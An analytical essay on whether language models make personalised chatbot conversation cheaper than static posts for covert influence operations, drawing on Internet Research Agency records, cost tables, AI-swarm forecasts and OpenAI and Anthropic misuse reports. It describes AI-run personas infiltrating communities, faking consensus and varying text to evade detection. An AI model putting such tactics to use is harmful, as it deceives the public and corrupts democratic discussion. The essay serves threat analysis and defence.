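# Personalised conversation or static posts: how language models change the economics of influence operations

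## Static posts, tailored messages and conversations: definitions and a cost formula

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change what an audience believes or does. The people behind it usually hide who they are. For example, a government office may post as a local newspaper, or a contractor in one country may write as a worried parent in another. Most operations of the social media era have relied on static content, meaning posts, articles, images and videos that are the same for everyone who sees them. Operators could always talk to their targets one at a time, but each conversation took up an employee's time. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now hold such conversations for very little money. Operators already use them for some of their work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations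 among seven kinds of misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Researchers disagree about whether operators will move from posting to talking, and much of the disagreement is about how much each method costs per person persuaded.

### Covert is not the same as false

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines influence operations by their concealment, whether or not the message is true. By contrast, the Senate Intelligence Committee, in its inquiry into Russian interference in the 2016 US election, defined disinformation as the intentional spread of false information to deceive. A government that lies under its own name is therefore spreading disinformation, but under this definition it is not running an influence operation. An operator with a good enough disguise may never need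 to lie about the facts. In 2016, for example, Russian military intelligence stole thousands of emails from the Democratic National Committee and released them through an invented "hacktivist". *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) recounts that the emails were real and that their release led to the resignation of the committee's chair.

A lot of the material in influence operations is neither true nor false. In November 2016, for example, Russian operators paid to promote an Instagram post from an account called "Blacktivist" that urged readers to "choose peace and vote for Jill Stein". The post gave fact-checkers nothing to correct, but it deceived readers about who was speaking.

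### The Internet Research Agency

That account belonged to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St. Petersburg funded by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. Its American work between 2014 and 2018 is the usual baseline for an operation run by people, because US prosecutors obtained its internal records and published many of them. The claims below that draw on those records are detailed, but they are allegations.

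The IRA employed hundreds of people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, and by July 2016 more than 80 of them worked on the American audience. They wrote in day and night shifts to match US time zones and kept lists of US holidays. An FBI agent's affidavit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) puts spending at about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017, but that covered all of "Project Lakhta", which also targeted Russians, Ukrainians and EU citizens. Dividing $12 million by the number of Americans reached would therefore overstate the cost of reaching each one.

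From January to June 2018, the project budgeted a little over $60,000 for advertisements on Facebook, $6,000 for advertisements on Instagram, and $18,000 for "bloggers" and "developing accounts" on Twitter. Together, these made up less than 1 percent of its proposed budget for those six months, which exceeded $10 million. The rest had to cover salaries, offices, servers and a string of Russian news sites. In *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns*, Swed and Giemza expect AI to overturn this cost structure by moving costs "from salaries to software".

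Most of the IRA content that Americans saw was mass posts. As many as 126 million Facebook users could have seen its content between January 2015 and August 2017. One page, "Stop A.I." (short for "Stop All Invaders"), reached about 1.39 million people in one week of July 2017.

The same staff also wrote to Americans individually. The indictment of February 2018, which the BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry* prints in full, describes an internal list of more than 100 real Americans whom the IRA had approached through its personas, the invented or stolen identities it used for posts and conversations. The list gave each person's contact details, a summary of their political views and the favours the IRA had asked for. In July 2017 the persona "Bertha Malone" chatted with an American about helping to run the "Stop A.I." page. The American wanted assurance that this would not lead to jail and, after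 a casual reassurance, replied "i trust you".

In nearly all the private exchanges in these documents, the IRA was recruiting people to hold signs, host rallies, manage pages and pass on links. They contain no evidence that it paid staff to persuade ordinary voters one by one, which would have been expensive at human wages.

### Tailoring and interaction

Discussions of "personalised" propaganda tend to merge tailoring and interaction. A message is tailored if someone wrote it for that particular reader, and interactive if someone will answer when the reader writes back. Russian influence operations have included every combination of the two.

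An IRA advertisement from May 2016 read "Donald wants to defeat terrorism … Hillary wants to sponsor it". All readers saw the same text, which was not a reply to any of them.

Tailored content can also be one-way. In October 2017 one IRA employee advised colleagues to reach LGBT people of colour with short text in large type, a colourful picture, and no images that favoured white people. A post made this way targets a narrow group but still doesn't respond to its readers. An operator can tailor content even more narrowly, down to an email for a single named person.

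Paid "trolls" interact with people without tailoring their messages. The Senate Intelligence Committee describes a troll as someone hired to engage in dialogue online and to comment on social media and news sites. Such a commenter can respond to anyone with the same talking points.

An exchange with a Texas activist had both properties. In June 2016, IRA staff posing as Americans talked with the activist, who advised them to focus on "purple states", which either party could win. In August, IRA staff wrote again using the persona "Matt Skiber", mentioned the advice, described the rallies now planned for Florida and asked for help publicising them. The activist agreed.

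If tailored messages do no better than generic ones in an experiment, a conversation might still do better. A chatbot may persuade people by answering their objections, even without any information about who they are.

Interactive content also differs in who can see it. A private chat has one recipient, and outsiders rarely learn of it. Everyone who scrolls past can also see a public reply, and for them it works as a static post. The operator therefore gets both a conversation with one person and a cheap post to a crowd. Small closed groups fall in between. Goldstein and colleagues cite reporting that Iranian agents had joined small Israeli WhatsApp groups and Telegram channels to spread divisive material.

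### Receiving and accepting

A message changes a mind in two steps. The person has to receive it, which means seeing it and taking it in, and then has to accept it. Political scientists call this the receive-accept model and associate it with John Zaller's work of the early 1990s. In symbols:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, given receipt)

The two probabilities multiply, so a message has no effect if nobody reads it or if everyone who reads it dismisses it. The same trait can also raise one probability and lower the other. In Zaller's account, people who follow politics closely receive the most messages and are also the best equipped to resist them.

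Receiving a message and accepting it depend on different things. Who receives a message depends on money, accounts and platform rules. Goldstein and colleagues note that people are less likely to accept a message when its argument is poor or contradicts what they already believe. They also cite a study by Christopher Bail and colleagues that compared Twitter users who had interacted with IRA accounts in late 2017 with users who had not. The first group had certainly received messages from those accounts, but the study found no substantial effect on their political attitudes or on their feelings about the other party.

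Counting views or likes therefore measures only the first step. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous test of influence is a change in behaviour, compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. Most experiments measure attitudes instead, which are easier to collect, but still compare exposed and unexposed people. If 40 percent of an unexposed group support a policy and 42 percent of an otherwise similar exposed group do, the persuasive effect is two percentage points. That is a net gain of two supporters per hundred people exposed, after subtracting anyone the message turned against the policy. Many studies instead report the average shift on a 0-to-100 attitude scale, where a two-point shift does not mean that two people in a hundred changed sides.

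### The cost of one persuaded person

Both steps enter the formula for comparing methods:

cost per persuaded person = (production + reach + upkeep of accounts) ÷ (people exposed × persuasive effect)

Production is the cost of making the content. For a chatbot, it includes inference (the computation that produces each reply) and the wages of anyone who supervises it. Reach is what the operator pays to put a message in front of people or to draw them into a chat. Upkeep is the cost of the fake accounts, the proxy servers that disguise their location, and replacements for accounts that platforms delete.

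The IRA's records indicate what reach costs. In July 2017 the persona "Helen Christopherson" told some Washington activists that $80 of Facebook advertising would reach about 10,000 people, or 0.8 cents each. Getting people to act is harder. The IRA's advertisements for its Florida rallies in August 2016 reached more than 59,000 users and about one in seven clicked, and a click takes far less commitment than a conversation.

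The figures in this example are invented, except for the 0.8 cents. An operator can spend $8,000 on reach, which buys either a million views of a post or 4,000 chat participants at $2 each. The post moves one viewer in 2,000. The chat moves one participant in 20, whether a language model or an employee runs it. The employee needs half an hour per chat and earns $6 an hour.

| Invented figures | Post | Chat run by a model | Chat run by staff |
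|---|---|---|---|
| Production | $200 | $200 | $12,000 |
| Reach | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Upkeep of accounts | $1,800 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| People exposed | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Persuasive effect | 0.05 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| People persuaded | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Cost per persuaded person | $20 | $50 | $109 |

The chat is a hundred times as persuasive as the post but still costs two and a half times as much per person persuaded. Replacing staff with a model cuts the chat's cost from $109 to $50 per person persuaded, but making the model's replies free would save only another dollar. Most of the remaining cost is recruitment, and the chat would match the post only if the operator could recruit people for 50 cents each. The actual cost of recruiting a chat partner is therefore one of the most important numbers in the dispute.

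The other is the effect of the post. If the post persuades one viewer in 5,000 instead of one in 2,000, it persuades 200 people, and both methods cost $50 per person persuaded. An ordinary experiment could not distinguish these two rates. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 points on an opinion that half the public holds, a researcher would need roughly 16 million people in each group. Detecting the chat's five-point effect would take only about 1,600 per group.

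The formula also covers only the cost of persuasion, whereas some operations aim to distract people or to stir up those who already agree. It counts every persuaded person equally, although the IRA plainly valued a rally organiser above a casual reader. It has no term for how long the effect of persuasion lasts.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who discover a live operation can seldom estimate the denominator of that formula, because they do not know what the operator wants and cannot poll the audience before and after the operation. Nimmo designed the Breakout Scale for this situation. It sorts operations into six categories by how far their messages travel beyond where the operator planted them.

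In Category One, a message stays within one community on one platform. A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017, for example, produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and ended within a couple of hours. Category Two operations either spread to new communities on a single platform or post on several platforms without spreading on any. In Category Three, the message spreads across several platforms. In Category Four, the mainstream press picks it up, as when the Los Angeles Times embedded tweets from two IRA accounts in a 2017 story about Starbucks and refugees. An operation reaches Category Five when a celebrity or politician repeats the message, and Category Six when it leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or involves a call for violence.

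Operations can move up or down the categories. The IRA reached Category Six in 2016, but by October 2019 it was in Category Two, with its remaining effort almost entirely on Instagram.

Nimmo points out that a high category does not prove a large effect. One of the IRA's Category Six events was a pair of opposing rallies in Houston in May 2016. The IRA's Facebook invitation encouraged people to bring firearms, but fewer than a dozen protesters came, facing about 60 counter-protesters, and nobody was hurt.

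The scale has the opposite fault when applied to conversations. A chatbot that persuaded ten thousand voters in private messages on one platform would stay in Category One, because nothing it wrote would have spread. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes this criticism and quotes a similar remark by Anthropic from April 2025. Anthropic's remark was prompted by an influence-as-a-service operation (a campaign that a private firm runs for paying clients) whose fake personas worked by building relationships. The paper proposes a wider framework that also covers one-to-one exchanges between people and AI systems.

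## The case that cheap conversation changes the economics

Some researchers expect operators to move from posting to conversation, mainly because language models reduce the labour it takes. The Internet Research Agency's staff could chat with an activist in Texas, but there were too few of them to chat with people across the state. A model that replies for a few cents removes that limit, so these researchers expect operators to use conversation on the scale at which they now use posts.

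### The 2023 forecast

Goldstein and colleagues set out an early version of the argument in a January 2023 report. It came out of a collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that included a workshop with 30 specialists in October 2021. The report sorts the likely effects of language models using the ABC framework from disinformation research: the actors behind a campaign, their behaviour (how they run it) and the content they put out. A campaign can be genuine in one respect and fake in another, as when real activists use automation to look more numerous.

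The authors expected more people to run influence operations, since cheap text makes them possible for those who could never pay for a troll farm. One researcher had already trained a freely available model on posts from the forum 4chan and posted more than 30,000 of its messages there in three days. The authors also thought that firms selling propaganda would benefit, and that developers would struggle to deny them access because marketing agencies have many lawful uses for a model. They expected the content to contain fewer foreign-sounding mistakes and less of the copied text that gives fake accounts away.

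Conversation belongs under behaviour, as a new tactic. The report describes "personalized chatbots that interact with targets one-on-one", which might take the form of social media personas, email correspondents or fake customer support. It offers little direct evidence for this tactic. It cites a study in which talking with a chatbot influenced people's intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine, and a field experiment in which researchers sent over 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators. Students wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote the rest. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics and at indistinguishable rates on others. Response rates don't measure persuasion, but an operator needs a reply before a conversation can begin.

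In the report, Goldstein and colleagues also listed what they could not predict, including who would invest in the technology. A determined government, they wrote, might pay for a model designed for influence and train it on data about what users engage with. It might equally decide not to, because models could already write a convincing tweet, and a more capable model adds little if operations work by showering "attention-bound humans" with short posts. The researchers also did not know when easy tools for generating text would reach the public, or whether social norms would restrain their users.

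Commercial demand has since made language models widely accessible. In 2022 the authors saw "little interactivity or long-range dialogue" in the models then available, and no free online tool that gave the public unrestricted use of the best ones. Hundreds of millions of people now talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). An operator can rent or download a fluent model that somebody else paid to develop. The point about attention still holds, because cheaper replies do not give people more time to read them.

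### Fourteen minutes of wages against five cents of computation

An employee who chats for a living must be paid for every minute, including while the other person types. Hackenburg and colleagues had people and models argue for British policy positions in text chats, and the median chat in their first study lasted 14 minutes. At a hypothetical wage of $12 an hour, that is $2.80 of labour. A model costs only its inference, which *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) puts at about five cents per conversation, for chats with people who had responded to an advertisement on Meta's platforms.

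The comparison overstates the model's cost advantage in two ways. An employee can handle several text chats at once, and three at a time would cut the labour cost to 93 cents per chat. The five-cent conversations were also probably much shorter. The researchers counted any chat in which the user typed at least one message, and in a survey experiment in the same paper the chatbot typed a median of 281 words per conversation. The models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested averaged 294 words per reply, with six replies in a typical chat. Six times the text might cost 30 cents, still only about a third of the 93 cents for human labour.

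A model can also hold many conversations at once. If 5,000 people write back in the hour after a news event, answering them all within that hour at 14 minutes each would take nearly 1,200 employees working one chat at a time, many times the size of the IRA's American team. An operator using a model can instead rent more computing power for an hour.

Employees are also a security risk. Goldstein and colleagues describe how people linked to the IRA hired freelance journalists to write for its front publications. The journalists did not know who they were working for, and the scheme came to light when they looked more closely at the publications. An operator that runs a model on its own computers has no hired writers who could expose it, although a rented model leaves records with its developer.

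*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) says that human operators could write plausible messages, "but they were expensive, slow, and difficult to scale". Hackenburg and colleagues found that their models moved opinions more than professional canvassers did, so they think wealthy campaigns could use AI "to substitute for, rather than merely supplement" the persuaders they now employ for text-based work. The canvassers in the study earned £140 an hour, or about £33 for 14 minutes.

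### What falling prices add

Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. American businesses paid an effective price of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September, according to data from the corporate spending platform Ramp reported in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 percent. The effective price also fell partly because customers moved to simpler models, which an influence operator can do too. At 68 cents per million, five cents pays for about 74,000 tokens of reading and writing, roughly the length of a short novel.

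Estimates of the yearly fall differ widely. Epoch AI, a research group, put it at 13-fold in September 2026. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one earlier estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold for a fixed level of performance, and another of about threefold on a set of competition mathematics problems. The table below applies Epoch AI's figure to the five-cent conversation.

| | Per conversation | 100,000 conversations |
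|---|---|---|
| Employee at $12 an hour, one chat at a time | $2.80 | $280,000 |
| Employee at $12 an hour, three chats at a time | $0.93 | $93,000 |
| Model at the 2025 price | $0.05 | $5,000 |
| Model after a 13-fold fall | $0.004 | $400 |

The last step saves less than $5,000, which would be a tiny part of a budget like the IRA's, but it matters more to an operator who wants to sustain conversations. Suppose a thousand personas each hold one such conversation every day for a year. Wages would cost about $1 million at one chat per employee, while inference would cost $18,000 at the 2025 price and $1,400 after the fall. An operator could then afford to have a model chat for months with people who may never change their minds.

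These figures exclude the cost of finding people to talk to. The five-cent conversations each required about $3.63 of advertising. With advertising included, replacing an employee who costs $2.80 per conversation with a model cuts the total from $6.43 to $3.68, a saving of 43 percent instead of 98. Mass conversation therefore needs a cheaper way to reach people than buying advertisements.

### Malicious AI swarms

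Accounts that are already part of a community do not have to advertise to find people to talk to. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of large groups of AI-run accounts that join online communities and stay there. The version in *Science* (2026) has 22 authors, including the journalist Maria Ressa and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue shared objectives while varying what they say. The agents adapt as people and platforms respond, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older botnets mostly repeat a script on a schedule.

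In the scenario that Schroeder and colleagues describe, the agents first map who talks to whom and what each community believes. They then join the communities, using suitable slang, realistic photographs and irregular posting hours. They test many versions of a message and pass the ones that get a response to the other accounts. One operator could run thousands of personas this way. The accounts stay for months or years and gradually shift a community's discussion.

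The paper identifies manufactured consensus as the most worrying result. It argues that people adjust their opinions more to what those around them seem to think than to evidence. If apparently unconnected people in left-wing and right-wing groups all start making the same point, a reader will reasonably take their agreement as a sign that the point is sound. But a crowd's judgement is useful only when its members judge independently, and a swarm makes one operator's opinion look like thousands of separate ones.

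The authors contrast this with the IRA's 2016 Twitter operation, in which one percent of users saw 70 percent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They acknowledge that the IRA also wanted to spread distrust, but they think the case shows the "cost, cadence, and iteration limits" of human staff. That diagnosis is debatable, because more staff writing more posts for the same one percent would not have helped much. Swarms would do better only if their accounts got into communities that the IRA's accounts never reached, which is still a projection.

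### Which gains need a conversation

Several of the gains in the swarm argument do not involve talking with a target at all.

| Gain | What produces it | Must a target join in? |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of a majority | Many accounts that post and like | No |
| Escape from detectors that look for copied text | Varied wording and timing | No |
| Better-tested messages | Engagement figures for many versions | No, though replies reveal objections |
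| Acceptance in a small group | Weeks of answering other members | Yes |
| Trust in a persona | Memory of earlier exchanges | Yes |
| Overcoming one person's doubts | Replies to what that person wrote | Yes |

Manufactured consensus, which is central to the swarm argument, mainly requires many accounts. The personas could even argue with each other in public, and anyone scrolling past would still see static content. In 2023, Goldstein and colleagues treated this as a change in content, and expected varied text to let small groups look much larger online than they are. Language models make this kind of operation cheaper by reducing the labour of writing posts rather than the labour of conversing with individual readers.

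Choosing an audience may take no fake accounts at all. Yayboke, in *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, urges the United States to use AI agents in its own campaigns abroad. The agents would find out which sources people read in a closed country, how influential each one is and when to release a message. An operator could use the answers to place a single article. (Yayboke is also chief operating officer of an AI company, FilterLabs.AI.)

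Conversation matters most in small groups. A newcomer who joins a WhatsApp group of 40 people and never answers anyone will probably not gain influence. One who chats pleasantly about football for two months might, and has then reached all 40 without buying an advertisement. But reaching 100,000 people this way takes 2,500 groups, each with a persona that remembers its members and replies at plausible hours. Hardly any employer could hire enough people to do that, whereas running a language model to do it costs little. If cheap conversation does change the economics, small groups are a likely place for it, provided that platforms don't remove the accounts and the other members let them in.

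### No confirmed swarms at scale

Some of the same researchers offer one reply. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, an October 2026 paper on Africa, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They write that the components exist but that such networks are "not yet proven to be widely deployed".

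The paper sorts AI-enabled operations into four levels of increasing autonomy. At the first level, people use models to write, translate or vary their messages. At the second, people still largely direct networks of distinct personas. At the third, agents respond to engagement and change their messages or targets with less supervision. At the fourth, which the paper treats as speculative, swarms revise their own intermediate goals. An operator who wanted thousands of unsupervised conversations would need at least the adaptive agents of the third level.

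Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect hybrid operations to come first, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and access to accounts while models supply volume and translation. Models perform worse in many African languages than in English, and a grammatical sentence can still get the local politics wrong. Automated moderation has the same weakness in those languages, so it does not simply protect their speakers. Schroeder and colleagues add that cheap political text from a model on an ordinary computer "does not establish the cost of a complete influence campaign". A hybrid operation still has to pay some people, although a few local speakers might serve many accounts.

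This reply is decisive against any claim that swarms have already transformed influence operations. It is weaker against a forecast that they will, particularly since outsiders would struggle to find a swarm that worked as described. That difficulty also makes the forecast hard to disprove.

Olejnik and colleagues, a team that includes Schroeder and four others who co-wrote the Africa or *Science* papers, simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents on an artificial social network. AI operators posted, and AI "civilians" read some of the posts. A model assessed each exposure, and a rule fixed before the run determined how far the civilian's opinion moved. The researchers then compared the outcome with a run that had no operators. Software can evidently coordinate a campaign of that size. How far opinions moved depended on the rule the researchers had chosen, and they do not present the result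 as an estimate of real-world persuasion.

Experts tend to expect diffuse harm. *AI swarms and democracy* (Gollwitzer, 2026) reports a multi-round survey in which 63 experts from eight fields proposed threats and countermeasures, and 47 of them rated the list. The raters considered 29 of 41 threats likely within two years. They rated false political narratives the most likely threat, and swayed elections the most severe but the least likely. Renée DiResta, who co-wrote the 2023 forecast, accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but still treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

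## The case that static content remains the better purchase

In her October 2026 essay, DiResta distinguishes between producing propaganda and influencing people with it. She opens with examples of production. Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce articles.

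Posts may still be the best choice for an operator who wants to persuade people, and operators with other aims have even less reason to hold conversations. The case for static content rests on scarce attention, those other aims, and what paying clients reward. Most of the supporting research is not about chatbots, so applying it to them takes some inference.

### Attention is scarcer than text

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, because misinformation is limited by demand and distribution rather than supply. The internet already held more false stories than people wanted to read, and a small minority did most of the reading. On this view, a model that writes a thousand more stories mostly gives that minority more to choose from. They were also doubtful about tailoring, because even if a model can write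 a separate message for each voter, the operator still has to learn about the voter and deliver the message. In 2025, after a year of national elections in many countries, Simon and Altay still thought the evidence did not justify the level of alarm.

A conversation requires far more attention than a post. A typical chat in Hackenburg and colleagues' first study took 14 minutes, long enough to scroll past nearly 170 posts at five seconds each. Someone who won't read a paragraph from a stranger is unlikely to chat with that stranger for 14 minutes.

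Later evidence mostly fits the argument about supply. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the analysis company Graphika, found that AI had made production faster and larger in scale, rather than making campaigns more sophisticated as researchers had expected. An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 allows a rough comparison, because the same people used ChatGPT both for social media comments and for articles that they pitched to online publications. The comments drew few likes, views or replies, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), while one outlet that ran the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The follower count doesn't show how many people read the articles, so the gap in readership is unknown. Still, the text cost little to produce in both cases, and only the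 articles came with an audience that the publications had already built.

However, the argument counts against extra posts as well as chats. If keen readers already have all the propaganda they want, another thousand posts will change very little, and an operator should spend the money on distribution. Static content is the better purchase only because it is cheaper to distribute. The Internet Research Agency paid less than a cent to show someone a post, whereas people have to agree to a chat.

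AI swarms can also help distribute content, because their accounts like, share and reply to posts. If a platform's ranking system counts this activity as real interest, it will show the posts to more people. That would weaken the claim that AI affects only the supply of content, but it would benefit static posts rather than personalised conversation.

A better argument for conversation is that people can want to talk without wanting propaganda. Someone who never reads political articles might chat for months with a persona that shares an interest in gardening. The operator's audience would then not be limited by demand for false stories. But the operator would still have to turn the conversation to politics without losing the person's interest or trust.

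### Changing the subject

Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who direct the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, study propaganda whose aim does not require changing anyone's beliefs. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), they describe their work on Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The operators post a story online, then use social media influencers to spread it in communities inclined to believe it. If this works, ordinary users start repeating the story without knowing where it came from.

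The researchers followed 11 such stories over a year and a half. In one, Zelenskyy had bought a villa in Egypt, and in another, his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery in New York. Many of the stories contained a word that people had not previously used with Zelenskyy's name, so the researchers could track a story without collecting millions of posts. They measured the share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy that also contained that word. For a story about a yacht, the share was close to zero beforehand. In the week after a story appeared, it made up an average of about 8 percent of the conversation about Zelenskyy.

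Linvill thinks this can be as powerful as changing minds. A politician who sees thousands of people discussing Zelenskyy's shopping may conclude that voters think he is corrupt, whether or not they do. Beliefs about what other people believe are called higher-order beliefs, and *Authoritarian Propaganda* (Huang and Chen, 2026) includes them among the things propagandists try to shape.

Private chats are a poor way to spread a smear because they add nothing to the public conversation unless the people in them go on to post something. A smear also benefits from a fixed detail that thousands of strangers can repeat, such as the word "Cartier". Private conversations that each take their own course leave people with no common story to pass on.

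The 8 percent figure does not distinguish posts that mock the Cartier story from posts by people who believe it, because both contain the same word. The 11 stories were also well documented, and stories that nobody repeats are less likely to be documented, so the campaign's typical story may do worse. Without knowing what Storm-1516 spent, we cannot compare its cost with that of a chat campaign.

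Other operators try to make an opinion look popular. A Chinese operation that OpenAI named "Sneer Review" used ChatGPT to write comments criticising a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party. It then used ChatGPT to write a long article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). The operators often generated both a post and its replies, so no real person had to join in.

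Propaganda can also work as a show of strength. According to Huang and Chen's review of research on authoritarian states, some governments deter dissent with messages that citizens privately disbelieve, because the messages demonstrate how much the state can organise. Such a display has to be public, which again rules out private chats. This applies only weakly to influence operations abroad, because a foreign operator usually hides its identity and has no police force to frighten readers with.

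Most of these aims still involve persuading somebody. Russia presumably gains from talk about jewellery only if it has some further effect, such as a legislator voting against aid to Ukraine or a supporter of aid deciding that defending it is too embarrassing. Changing the conversation therefore reduces the number of people the operator has to persuade, perhaps to a few hundred politicians and editors. For an operator with that plan, the cost per persuaded voter is the wrong measure, so using a chatbot to lower it doesn't help.

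### The client as the audience

Suppose an official in Moscow pays a contractor to weaken German support for Ukraine. The official cannot see whether the campaign has changed any Germans' minds, and the contractor cannot easily prove that it has, since support might have fallen because heating bills rose. But both can see how many comments the contractor posted and how many newspapers wrote about the campaign. If next year's contract depends on those numbers, the contractor has a reason to raise them even when another method would persuade more Germans.

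Leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor with a little over 100 staff, show something close to this. In August 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of the agency's files to the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the Estonian news site Delfi. The agency and another contractor, Struktura, ran the Doppelganger operation. They cloned the websites of newspapers such as *Bild* and the *Washington Post* and planted one story on each clone, while the other links led to the real newspaper. Staff then posted comments on social media to send people to the clones.

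Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, examined the files and concluded that the agency's most important audience was its client, the Russian presidential administration (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid*, podcast, 2024). One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about the agency's work. Employees translated extracts from foreign coverage into Russian and pasted in the newspapers' logos, sometimes translating those too. In some reports to funders, they boasted of this coverage before giving any figures for what they had done. A promotional video for the presidential administration mentioned the exposure, and the name "Doppelganger", in its first sentence.

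Nearly all of that coverage was presumably hostile, since its subject was a Russian deception, but the agency could still present it as proof that the West considered the campaign a threat. Rid thinks exposure once tended to end an operation but helped this one win funding. He still supports exposing operations, but wants journalists to avoid exaggerating how powerful the operations are and governments to take down their infrastructure.

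Rid explains why a contractor would rely on press cuttings by comparing two Russian operations from 2016 as if neither had been exposed. Military intelligence could still have shown its superiors the headlines about the emails it had stolen, but the Internet Research Agency would have had only its engagement figures, which he finds unimpressive. He rates the Social Design Agency's figures slightly higher, but thinks its operation would presumably have been quite ineffective without the exposure. Rid says that propagandists were already overstating how easily they could measure their effects during the Cold War, and that some later admitted doing so for money and promotions.

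The files are better evidence of what the agency thought would please its client than of what the client believed. Many lack dates or addressees, and Rid infers their purpose from their contents. We also cannot tell from them whether the agency considered conversation and rejected it. Rid found only one reference to AI in the files, a June 2023 memo with instructions for staff to run memes through "GPT Chat" in the style of Monet, Gauguin and other artists. It would have been unusual for a contractor to propose a large chat campaign at that time.

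The same incentive could even push contractors towards chatbots. The US Justice Department stressed AI when it announced its action against Doppelganger, although the leaked files barely mention AI. If a few AI-styled memes can help an operation get into a government press release, an exposed network of chatbots designed to persuade would get many more headlines. A contractor who sells notoriety might build one whether or not it persuaded anybody.

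### Reports to the boss, written with ChatGPT

Operators' use of ChatGPT is more recent evidence of what their superiors want. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes the Iranian operation and a Russian one in Latin America that OpenAI named "Dark Clark". The Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unidentified superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign content. Antoniuk notes that the Iranians also drafted internal reports with ChatGPT.

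Lautman (2026) writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that some of the Russian reports exaggerated the operators' successes or claimed credit for events that had happened without them. The operators also claimed credit for a fabricated story about Argentina's president, Javier Milei, buying Cartier collars for his dogs. Earlier investigators had linked that story to Politology, a successor to Prigozhin's network. OpenAI could not establish whether Politology was behind Dark Clark, so the claim may have been true, or the operators may have taken credit for someone else's work.

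Other claims partly checked out. The operators reported emailing schools in Lima in the name of a local education authority and telling them to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles detest. OpenAI confirmed that stories about such events had appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. The claim that schools obeyed and sent back photographs comes from the operators' own reports, so press coverage was again the part of the result that an outsider could verify.

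Several Chinese cases look similar. The people behind Sneer Review had ChatGPT write a performance review of their work. Someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked it to edit status reports on covert operations, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group of accounts that had ChatGPT polish work reports, extract usernames and format data for worksheets.

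Reports to superiors are ordinary in any bureaucracy and do not by themselves prove that reporting distorts the work. Huang and Chen write that in authoritarian states, subordinates use upward messages to show loyalty and competence, and superiors use them to monitor people they cannot watch directly. A truthful report helps both groups, but the exaggerations in the Russian reports suggest that the operators expected a reward for apparent success, which is stronger evidence of distortion.

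OpenAI also sees only what people type into its own models. An operator could write posts with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run in private, and use ChatGPT only for paperwork. To OpenAI, that operator would seem to do little else. The cases are therefore good evidence that operators care about reporting, but not of how they divide their time.

### If clients paid for conversations

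A contractor could count conversations too. Every chat leaves a transcript showing its start time, length and number of replies, and a client could agree to pay for each chat that lasted ten minutes. The chatbot could ask people for their opinion at the beginning and the end. An official might be far more impressed by a transcript in which a voter gradually changes sides than by a chart of views.

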